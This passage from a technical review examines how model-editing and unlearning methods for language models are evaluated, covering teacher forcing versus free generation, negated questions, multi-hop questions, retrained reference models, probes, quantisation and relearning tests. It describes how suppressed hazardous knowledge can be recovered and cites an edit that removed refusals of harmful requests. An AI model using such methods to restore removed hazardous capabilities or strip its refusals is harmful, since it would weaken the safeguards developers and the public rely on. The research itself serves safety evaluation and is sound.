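Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions. It knew the answer to about a third of them. Its token accuracy with teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions it knew and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly distinguishes what the model knows from what it doesn't. Requiring the whole answer to match the reference was no better. The model passed on only 0.5% of the questions it knew, because it worded its answers differently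 from the reference. To measure locality, they propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual test inflates success. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, edited models to correct their wrong answers, and tested each edit separately. On Llama 2 7B, six methods averaged 38.5% success under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Average success on ZsRE also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8%, when the researchers changed only the test, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

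The average includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that store new facts in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE scored 1.2% and WISE scored 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%, still far below the published figures.

Yang and colleagues also changed the test one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of their questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

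| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

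For ROME, the last step lowers the score by 22.7 points, compared with 7.9 points for switching to free generation. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides whatever comes next. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began correctly with "April 1st" but went on to say that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. That model seems to have retrieved the fact but failed to stop, so part of the drop is not a failure of memory, though a user would still get a bad answer.

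All these figures describe single edits, and results after many successive edits are much worse.

Testing has only partly moved from teacher forcing to free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) also generates freely, but fixes the output at the length of the target answer, so its test can't catch errors that come after the answer. *KLOD* (2026) keeps teacher forcing for its main results and adds a check with free generation. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the strongest methods in that check reproduced at least 99.6% of the new facts on the original prompts, but only 48 to 62% on paraphrases. Free generation can therefore miss a failure when the test reuses the editing prompts.

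### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model could produce the new answer every time and still not treat it as a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and counted an answer as correct only if its tokens matched the new object exactly. This stricter rule alone lowered AlphaEdit's efficacy with Qwen on one dataset, Wiki-CounterFact, from 86.7% under the usual comparison of probabilities to 42.0%.

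Their running example is an edit that changes the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. A model that has learned the change should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also tested the reverse by editing the model with the statement that her language is *not* English and then asking the question without the negation. Last, they asked the edited model whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false.

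These are the results for MEMIT. In the two middle columns of figures, a low score is better, because the new object is the wrong answer.

| Dataset and model | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question | True-or-false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact, Llama | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| Multi-CounterFact, Qwen | 93.4% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 37.3% |
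| ZsRE, Llama | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| ZsRE, Qwen | 96.5% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact, Llama | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact, Qwen | 58.0% | 14.8% | 39.4% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE, Llama | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| MQuAKE, Qwen | 69.9% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 14.9% |

The other methods did about as badly. Across all nine, the edited Llama model gave the new object as its answer to 66.9% to 76.7% of the negated questions on Multi-CounterFact.

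Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits exploit shortcuts, and compare editing with adversarial attacks. An attacker can add faint noise to a picture of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon, although the picture looks nothing like one. Editing has the similar aim of producing a chosen output with the smallest possible change. The search for the edit favors changes that make the model output "English" after "Darrieux", and it includes no cases in which "English" would be wrong.

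Word order probably contributes. A language model processes text from left to right, and these methods take the key from the subject's last token. In the example, "Darrieux" comes before "is" or "is not", so the edited matrix returns the same value at that token in both cases. Only later processing can take the negation into account.

The results are consistent with the shortcut explanation but don't establish it. Liu and colleagues did not test unedited models on the negated questions, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from the edit. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often misjudge negated text anyway, and that using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts didn't solve the problem. "English" is also a natural word after "is not", even for a model that knows Darrieux spoke French. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama answered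 only 4.2 to 8.2% of the negated questions with the new object, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every method collapses on every dataset.

Results were better on the true-or-false test, which avoids negation. With Llama, most methods got around 60 to 70% right on three of the four datasets, so the edit often affected a differently worded task. Accuracy was still below efficacy in 67 of 72 comparisons. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap a little, because it leaves out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit but apparently keeps those that went from true to false, which count as failures. Liu and colleagues add that even a method that passed all their tests might not have changed what the model takes to be true.

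Some developers of editing methods have reached similar conclusions about their own work. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three editors, including UltraEdit, which several of them had helped build. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B and added a multiple-choice test that offers both the old and new answers.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Judged by a model | Chose the new answer |
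|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for a model that writes the new answer but doesn't choose it over the old one. This happens often with RLEdit and UltraEdit. It happens much less with AlphaEdit, which suggests that not all locate-then-edit methods have this problem. However, AlphaEdit also shifted the probabilities of unrelated answers more than the other two did.

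A separate *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed the method's main results on CounterFact using the usual scores, although AlphaEdit scored zero on ZsRE with one newer model, Phi3-3.8B. Reproducing the scores doesn't show whether they measure what the edit was intended to do.

### Questions that depend on the changed fact

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edited model also changes its answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Each of these multi-hop questions depends on a chain of two to four facts, and the paper used only chains in which the language model GPT-J already knew every fact. After edits with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions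 correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9%. The scoring was lenient, since a correct answer to any of three wordings was enough.

MQuAKE results are less reliable when all the edits for the benchmark's 3,000-question subset are applied together. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that these edits conflict and make 998 of the reference answers wrong. The ROME figures above avoid this problem because Zhong and colleagues edited the facts for one question at a time.

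*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why ROME fails here. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its location. Suppose an edit stores a new location in layer 5, but the model identifies the building only in a later layer. Layers run in order, so the model can no longer retrieve the new location from layer 5.

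Results from editing different layers fit this account. With the edit in layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered 28.3% of the questions in which the changed fact came first in the chain, but only 3.9% of those in which it came second. With the edit in layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. Writing the fact into six layers instead of layer 5 alone raised the average of the two figures from 16.1% to 31.6%, but cut locality on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%. Efficacy was 100% in both cases, so it showed neither the improvement nor the damage.

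It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* points out that model editing is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have debated for decades without finding a simple solution. For example, if a model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it is unclear whether the model should infer that someone moved it there or that it was always there. MQuAKE mostly avoids this problem because its questions follow a chain of facts to a definite answer. If an edit changes who the prime minister is, a model that still names the previous prime minister's wife is wrong, however the harder cases are settled.

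### What carries over to task vectors and grafts

Task vectors and grafts usually target a capability, so researchers judge success with a benchmark, a classifier or another model. The problem with comparing probabilities recurs when they test a language model on multiple-choice questions by checking which option it finds most probable. A model may rank the right option first and still be unable to produce it unaided. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports such a gap for its own modified form of fine-tuning, which scored 0.957 for ranking the taught answer and 0.196 for generating it. Standard fine-tuning generated the taught answer about a quarter as often as the modified form. The problem doesn't arise for the image classifiers that Ilharco and colleagues edited, because a classifier's output is its top-ranked label.

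Teacher forcing also affects the measurement of damage. Perplexity is a teacher-forced score, since the model predicts each token of a real text from the correct tokens before it. An edited model could keep nearly the same perplexity and still write worse text when it continues from its own words. For edits like the toxicity subtraction, where perplexity was the main check on fluency, it would help to examine long, freely generated texts too.

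The comparison with adversarial attacks is weaker for parameter transfer, because a task vector comes from fine-tuning on many examples and isn't optimised to produce one particular phrase. But researchers can still unintentionally fit an edit to the test when they use test scores to choose the scaling coefficient or the grafted layers, and some gains then disappear on held-out items.

A model used as a judge can grade answers correctly even when their wording varies, but replacing exact matching with a judge can also change the size of a result. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, AlphaEdit leads RLEdit by 5.5 points with exact matching and by 25.5 points with a judge. Gu and colleagues warn that judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and that long outputs can bias them when the right answer is only a few words. The personality ratings and harm scores discussed earlier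 also came from GPT models, so small differences between edits may depend on the judge.

For capabilities, the counterpart of a negated question is an input on which the new behaviour would be wrong. If a graft is meant to improve mathematical reasoning, the test could include problems with too little information to solve. The counterpart of a multi-hop question is a task that needs the capability as one step, such as a physics problem that involves algebra. The graft's depth may matter here too, because a graft in the later layers can't supply a result that earlier layers need, even if the model does well when the algebra is the whole task.

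## Has a removed capability been erased or only suppressed?

Suppose someone edits a model to remove facts about one author. Afterwards the model gets the author's birthplace wrong, and its other answers are as good as before. The weights may no longer contain the birthplace, or they may still contain it while another part of the network keeps it out of the answers. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these cases because the outputs are the same. The difference matters once other people can change the model, because a company that fine-tunes it for customer service, for example, could accidentally restore a suppressed fact.

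### The retrained reference

To tell erasure from suppression, researchers can compare the edited model with one that never learned the capability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call this the retain model. It is trained from scratch on only the retain set, which is the training data without the material to be forgotten. The capability is suppressed if some test recovers more of it from the edited model than from the retain model, and erased if no test does. Researchers can prove suppression with one such test, but they can't prove erasure because nobody can run every test.

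The reference's score is also the target for the edited model. An image classifier retrained without pictures of trees never answers "oak", so its accuracy on trees is 0%. A language model retrained without an author's biography still gets about 25% of four-choice questions right by guessing. If an edit pushes the score well below the reference's, it has changed the model in a way that leaving out the data would not have.

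Retraining a large language model usually costs too much, so researchers construct cases where they can easily train a reference model for comparison. The TOFU dataset contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove some, called the forget set. The reference is a copy fine-tuned without the forget set. There is usually no such copy for facts about real people, which a model learns in pretraining.

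### Scores below chance

If a model has no information about the answers to a set of 100 four-choice questions, its score will average 25%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. A score of 5% is very unlikely to occur by chance. A model that scores this low is choosing the right answers much less often than random guessing would, which it could hardly do unless something in its weights still distinguished them from the wrong ones. Someone with access to the model's output probabilities might recover many of the answers by choosing the option with the lowest probability.

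This reasoning works only if the model has to choose one of the four options. A model that writes gibberish scores 0% without knowing anything. A model that always answers "A" can also score far below 25% if "A" is rarely right. Evaluators can rule out both explanations by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and shuffling their order.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found a similar pattern inside a model. They removed facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2 3B with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Then they converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and checked whether the right answer was more probable than a randomly chosen wrong one. In layers 18 to 27, it was more probable only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing,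 so those layers still distinguished right answers from wrong ones but favored the wrong ones.

To explain this, Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Erasing a fact should weaken the positive influences. With most of the methods they tested, the negative influences instead grew by more than the positive ones shrank, which suggests that the edits suppressed the knowledge but left it largely intact. Their own method, SSIUU, penalises growth in the negative influences, and with it the result of the layer-by-layer test was near 50%. These measurements are consistent with hidden knowledge but don't prove it, because each product describes only how the output responds to a small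 change in one neuron.

### How close can a subtracted task vector come?

The subtraction experiments described earlier used a vector from fine-tuning on the unwanted task alone. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) start from a model trained on wanted and unwanted data together. Its task vector τ_m mixes the effects of both, and they look for a part of it, τ_F, to subtract.

In each layer, the inputs produced by the forget set vary mainly along a few directions, and so do those produced by the retain set. Let P_F and P_R be matrices that keep only what lies along the first and second set of directions. The method chooses τ_F to minimise

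‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + β‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

The first term is small when little of the original task vector still acts on the forget inputs. The second penalises effects on the retain inputs, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants β and γ weight the penalties. The method then subtracts τ_F in the usual way.

The exact solution, τ_F, keeps a fraction 1/(1 + γ + βσ²) of the task vector along each forget direction, where σ measures the direction's overlap with the retain set, from 0 to 1. If β were 9 and γ were 0, τ_F would keep all of the task vector along a direction with no overlap, but only a tenth of it along a fully shared one. Plain subtraction ignores this overlap, so it can also remove knowledge that the retained classes need.

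Tang and colleagues removed groups of five classes, such as trees, from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, and compared each edited model with one retrained without the group. Their overall score multiplies three numbers, each equal to 1 minus the gap to the retrained model, for accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and held-out test images. These are averages over three groups for classifiers that started from pretrained weights:

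| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test images | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00% | 99.98% | 80.52% | 1.000 |
| UNMERGE, best version | 0.11% | 99.80% | 79.31% | 0.985 |
| SalUn (relabels the forget set and retrains selected weights) | 6.12% | 99.94% | 80.52% | 0.937 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.27% | 95.10% | 72.81% | 0.858 |

UNMERGE comes within about a point of the reference on all three measures. It does less well on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, when the classifier starts from random weights, with the best version scoring 0.915 overall.

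Models with similar accuracy can still differ internally, so Tang and colleagues also compared their features. They measured the distance between the features of forget images and those of retain images, and reported its relative gap from the same distance in the retrained model. With random starting weights, the gap was 0.67 before the edit and about 0.10 after it for the two best versions. With pretrained starting weights, the gap was 0.22 without the edit and 0.25 to 0.32 with it, so this comparison gives no evidence that the edit brought the model closer to the retrained one.

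Comparing the weights directly did not show whether the edits had erased anything, because the distances were all similar. Two models retrained independently without trees were a relative distance of 0.72 to 0.73 apart. The unedited model was 0.75 from the retrained reference, and the edited models were 0.750 to 0.754 from it. The reference is therefore best treated as a range, using several retrained models to measure how much difference to expect by chance.

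Tang and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.2 3B with TOFU, whose "forget quality" score is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the edited model's answers and the reference's. The method scored 0.13, so the test found no clear difference, but the older method RMU also passed, with 0.09.

The right reference for comparison depends on what the editor wants to remove. When Tang and colleagues tried to remove only half of the pictures in each tree class, their method lowered accuracy similarly on both halves. A model retrained on the other half would still recognise trees. By that standard the edit removed too much, but it would suit someone who wanted to remove the whole concept.

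None of these comparisons measures how easily the removed classes could be recovered. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their feature distance measures how similar the distributions are, not whether a classifier could still extract the class from the features. Other methods test for recovery more directly, and they require progressively more access to the model.

### Rephrased questions

In the simplest check, which requires only the ability to query the model, an evaluator asks for the removed fact using paraphrases and multi-hop questions like those used to test fact edits. If the model gives the right answer more often than the reference does, the edit has failed. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the edit worked, because another wording might have produced the right one.

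Evaluators can also have a computer search for text that gets the model to give the answers, but that text may itself supply information. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which a 100-token string raised accuracy on a biology test to nearly 55%. The test has just under 1,300 four-choice questions. Each answer takes 2 bits to specify, so specifying 55% of them takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain those answers.

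This calculation shows only that the string has enough room to hold the answers. The search for it used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the string could contain the other answers unless they came from the model. In a more telling experiment, Feng and colleagues found a string using a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that they had overfitted to the test, then gave it to the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers or may just have helped the model use what it knew, but the result shows that a string can raise accuracy without recovering unlearned knowledge.

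### Probes

With access to a model's activations, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the removed content in them. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used probes to find traces of memorised text. They paired texts that a model could recite, such as a common software licence, with paraphrases that it couldn't. A probe trained on a single pair could succeed by recognising particular words, so they trained the probe on several pairs and tested it on a new one. As a baseline, they trained another probe to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised.

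On three models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, the probe for memorised text beat the baseline by 19 to 35 percentage points, averaged over layers. Part of this advantage has nothing to do with memory, because the probe still beat the baseline by 19 points on an untrained version of the smallest model with random weights, compared with 32 points on the trained model with the same texts. The two models differed most in the deeper layers, where the advantage disappeared in the untrained model.

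Rupa and Andy's clearest result comes from a tiny transformer that they trained to recite nine short strings, then trained to imitate the outputs of a second network that had never memorised any fixed string. The probability of reciting a string fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and ordinary prediction was as good as before. But a probe could separate memorised from control texts 92.2% of the time, compared with at most 66.1% in the second network. A trace of the memorised strings can therefore remain even when a model's outputs closely match those of a network that never learned them. Editing the tiny model with MEMIT also stopped the recitation, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

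The evidence from natural text is weaker. On Pythia-70M, the probe scored 92.9% before unlearning and 85.7 to 92.9% after each of four published unlearning methods. But the test used only seven memorised texts. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best result across layers two to six reached 92.9% in about one trial in twenty. That is a slightly harsh standard for a result from one layer, but seven texts are still too few to establish much.

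Probes can also score below chance. Rupa and Andy trained an edit to defeat their probe, and a new probe then put every held-out text in the wrong class. Swapping the two labels would give 100% accuracy, so the trace was still there, but an auditor who reported 0% would conclude that it was gone. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy. This correction also raises the scores of useless probes, to an average of 65.6% with seven test texts, so the result has to be compared with shuffled labels and not with 50%.

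Even a reliable probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe relied on from the activations of one layer in Pythia-70M. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still reproduced the texts, and the average probability per token fell by at most 11%. The trace was therefore largely separate from whatever produced the recitation. Any trace may matter in a privacy audit, but a probe can't establish that a capability remains, because it shows only that some information is present and not that the model can use it.

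### Lower numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantisation. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and an unlearning edit moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so rounding cancels the edit. If this happens to most weights, the rounded model is nearly the same as a rounded copy of the original, and the removed knowledge may return.

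*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites an experiment in which quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. This is strong evidence of suppression because rounding uses no training data and so can't teach the model the answers. But an edit can pass this test without erasing anything if its changes to the weights are larger than the rounding step. Rounding also damages models, so the evaluator should compare the result with a rounded copy of the unedited model. If that copy has lost the capability too, the test is uninformative.

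### Relearning

Relearning tests need the most access, since the evaluator trains the edited model further. The evaluator splits the forget set into two parts that share no facts, trains the model briefly on the first part, and tests it on the second. If accuracy on the second part rises, the model has given answers that the first part did not contain. Testing on the training items would only show that the model can learn.

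Some evaluators train on the retain set instead, which avoids showing the model any removed content. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an unlearned model correctly answered 29.9% of questions on a removed biology topic. After training on five examples from the retain set, it reached 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

Yang and colleagues used both designs. In one, they trained each edited model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the other, they trained it on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the removed facts. They tried three learning rates each time, reported the highest score during training, and averaged over three runs. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. Celebrity scores are accuracy on three-choice questions, and all started from 0%. Scores for TOFU's invented authors measure word overlap with the right answer.

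| Unlearning method | Celebrities, after a tenth of the forget set | Celebrities, after unrelated instructions | Invented authors, before relearning | Invented authors, after a tenth of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 14.0 | 88.0 |
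| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 17.8 | 31.8 |

The misleading starting accuracy of 0% makes the celebrity results look like widespread recovery. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of guessing, and then kept only the questions that the model got wrong, which produced the 0%. If further training merely reshuffled the model's guesses, accuracy on those questions would rise to about 33%. None of the scores after training on unrelated instructions exceeds 33%, so they are not evidence that this model retained the knowledge. In the other design, the scores for gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU do exceed 33%. Several of the scores are exact fractions of 19 (68.42% is 13/19), which suggests that the test sets were small.

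The TOFU results are more convincing. Pairing questions with the wrong answers gives an overlap of 19.7, and the edited models started at or below that level. After training on about four of the 40 answers in the forget set, the models edited with DPO and RMU came close to the original model's 90.4. The same training raised the overlap by only 14 points for the model edited with SSIUU, so the four answers alone probably taught much less than the other models regained. Comparison with a copy of Llama that had never been trained on the invented authors would have shown how much those answers taught, but the main results compare the methods only with one another.

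### When nothing comes back

A failed attempt at relearning doesn't show that a capability was erased if the model can no longer learn or answer anything. Ataee and Triantafillou tested this with 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each made with a different unlearning method meant to remove hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. They gave every version the same amount of relearning and measured how much accuracy it regained on those topics.

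They also measured how much each edit changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights. To estimate this sensitivity on a given collection of texts, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss for each weight. They then calculated how far these averages had moved from the original model's. A large shift on ordinary Wikipedia text is a sign of general damage.

| State of the edited model | Methods | Shift on ordinary text | Accuracy regained |
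|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | about 2% or less | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Judged by the last column alone, the collapsed models would rank among the most robust, even though gradient ascent had raised the perplexity of one of them on ordinary text roughly a thousandfold. The barely changed models also regained nothing, because they had lost almost nothing.

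How much accuracy a model can recover also depends on how much it lost. DPO had lowered accuracy on the removed topics by only 9.3% of its original value, compared with 48.4% for RMU, so there was much less to recover after DPO. Reporting recovery as a share of the loss would make the methods easier to compare.

Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with a larger shift on the forget set tended to recover more, with a correlation of 0.76 among the eight that had not collapsed. But three of those eight had barely changed, and the correlation may largely reflect the difference between those three and the other five. It is therefore weak evidence that the size of the shift predicts recovery.

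### What the extra training teaches

The main objection to relearning tests is that they may teach the model the answers instead of recovering them. The risk is greatest when the evaluator trains on the removed content itself. Rupa and Andy did this with a tiny transformer that had memorised a secret string. After edits to different parts of the network, the model output the secret again within one to three training steps. They conclude that the secret had never been removed.

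The step counts are weak evidence for this. The unedited model, which could already recite the secret, took two steps by the same measure, so a difference between one step and three means little. The comparison also lacked a network that had never seen the secret, and a small network might learn one short string very quickly. When Rupa and Andy trained the edited model on background text without the secret, its probability of reciting the secret stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps.

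Splitting the forget set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly even though it had never seen those facts, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. For example, right answers might be more detailed than wrong ones, or fit better with an author's name and country.

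We can correct for this by giving the reference model the same training. Here is an invented example with four-choice questions:

| | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model never trained on the forget set | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |

The edited model gained 30 points, but the reference gained 15 from the same training, so only the other 15 suggest retained knowledge. Even that difference could be chance if the test is short. If the measurements are independent, its standard deviation is about 9 points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000. The subtraction also assumes that both models learn equally well from the extra data. If the edit damaged the model's ability to learn, the difference will understate what it retained.

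*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) builds this comparison into a test for image classifiers. The relearning uses no real images, so it can't show the model the removed class. The researchers generate random feature vectors and feed them to the classifier's last layer. They use the vectors it classifies confidently as examples of the retained classes, and those it classifies least confidently as examples of the removed class. They retrain only the last layer on these examples, then test whether the model recognises real images of the removed class.

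A good result still doesn't prove that the model retained information about the class. A network trained on cars and buses has features for wheels and windows, which would help it recognise lorries even if its training data included none. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a matching model retrained without the class. Only recovery above that score suggests that some information about the removed class survived. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, and for some of them it exceeded that of the retrained model.

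### How the question format changes the result

Feng and colleagues also found that models generally relearned from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same form as the data used for unlearning. They tested one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from running text, and retrained each on both forms. An evaluator who doesn't know how the edit was made could retrain on a different form and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

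The scoring method also matters. One method shows the model all four options and checks which letter it finds most probable, while another leaves out the letters and checks which answer text it finds most probable. Feng and colleagues found that relearning largely restored the unlearned models' original accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored text, especially after unlearning with NPO. The results with the 100-token search strings were similar: accuracy was 53.9% for letters and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

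The model may have kept the knowledge in a form that helps it recognise an answer but not produce one, or the training may have taught it how to pick multiple-choice letters. Testing the reference model in the same formats would help show which explanation is right. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several formats, since a model that can still produce the removed information in any of them has not fully unlearned it.

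### Recovery without reversal

When a removed behaviour returns after training, the training may have undone the edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, reducing the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning the edited models on a general collection of instructions, of which about 0.1% were refusals, raised the rate to 61% and restored on average 69% of the lost behaviour.

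The weight edit was still almost entirely in place. Glass and colleagues found that an average of 0.4% of the edit had been undone across their 20 runs, which also included an edit for shorter answers and a second kind of training. In the runs where refusals returned, about 1% had been undone, and never more than 1.9%. Across the 20 runs, they found no significant correlation between how much of the behaviour returned and how much of the edit was undone.

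This differs from Yang and colleagues' explanation of relearning, in which further training disrupts the suppressors and exposes the old knowledge. Here the change that suppressed the behaviour survived, and the models came to refuse through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. The models may have used existing circuits that the edit had not changed, or training may have built new ones.

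Part of the edited models' recovery may have been ordinary learning, since the fine-tuning probably encouraged refusal by itself. It raised the unedited SOLAR 10.7B's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, and the edited version's from 4% to 62%. The other four unedited models refused nearly every harmful request from the start, so the same fine-tuning could hardly raise their rates. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned to refuse would show how much of the recovery was ordinary learning.

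The outcome also depended on the training. When Glass and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, only 2% of the refusal behaviour returned. Developers who want a removal to last therefore have to retest the behaviour after each round of training, not just check that the edit is still in the weights.

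## Was an added capability installed, or was an existing one unblocked?

A capability can remain in the weights after an edit seems to remove it, and it may also have been there before an edit seems to add it. Suppose a model solves 8% of a set of problems before an edit and 48% after it. The edit may have installed something the weights lacked, such as a way to factor polynomials. Or it may have unblocked an existing capability, for example by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. The score rises by 40 points either way, but an edit that only unblocks won't help a model that doesn't have the fault, and a change of settings might have worked just as well. Claude models acting as agents on WeightBench told blocked skills from missing ones at about chance.

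### Grafts from reasoning models

Lee and colleagues grafted layers from reasoning models into six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They chose instruction-tuned recipients partly to rule out one kind of unblocking. A base model often fails a test because it doesn't follow the instructions or formats its answer badly, so a graft could raise its score by fixing those problems without making it better at mathematics.

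The grafts raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems used to choose the layers (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.6). On two sets of 30 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the gains were 4.2 points (1.8 to 6.6) and 5.1 points (1.2 to 9.1). Equally wide grafts that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average, so just disturbing the recipient was not enough to produce the gains. Recipients with the chosen grafts still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere.

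The chosen layers could still have worked by removing an obstacle. Perhaps the recipients had been stopping too soon, since reasoning models write long solutions and the grafted models wrote longer ones than models with grafts elsewhere. To test this, Lee and colleagues made five ungrafted recipients continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever a solution ended before a set length. They tried two lengths. On the 87 problems, the graft beat both forced lengths in three models, but the shorter one beat the graft in the other two. On AIME, the graft beat both in four models, and the fifth scored near zero in every condition. Stopping too soon may therefore explain the gain on the easier problems in some models, but it doesn't explain most of the gains on AIME.

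The donors' own scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that the graft installed a capability. On the 413 held-out problems, five of the six grafted models improved, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and one lost 1.0 point. Two donors scored below their recipients on these problems, and one of those recipients improved anyway. In that case the graft can't simply have passed on a higher level of skill, although a donor that is worse overall may still be better at something.

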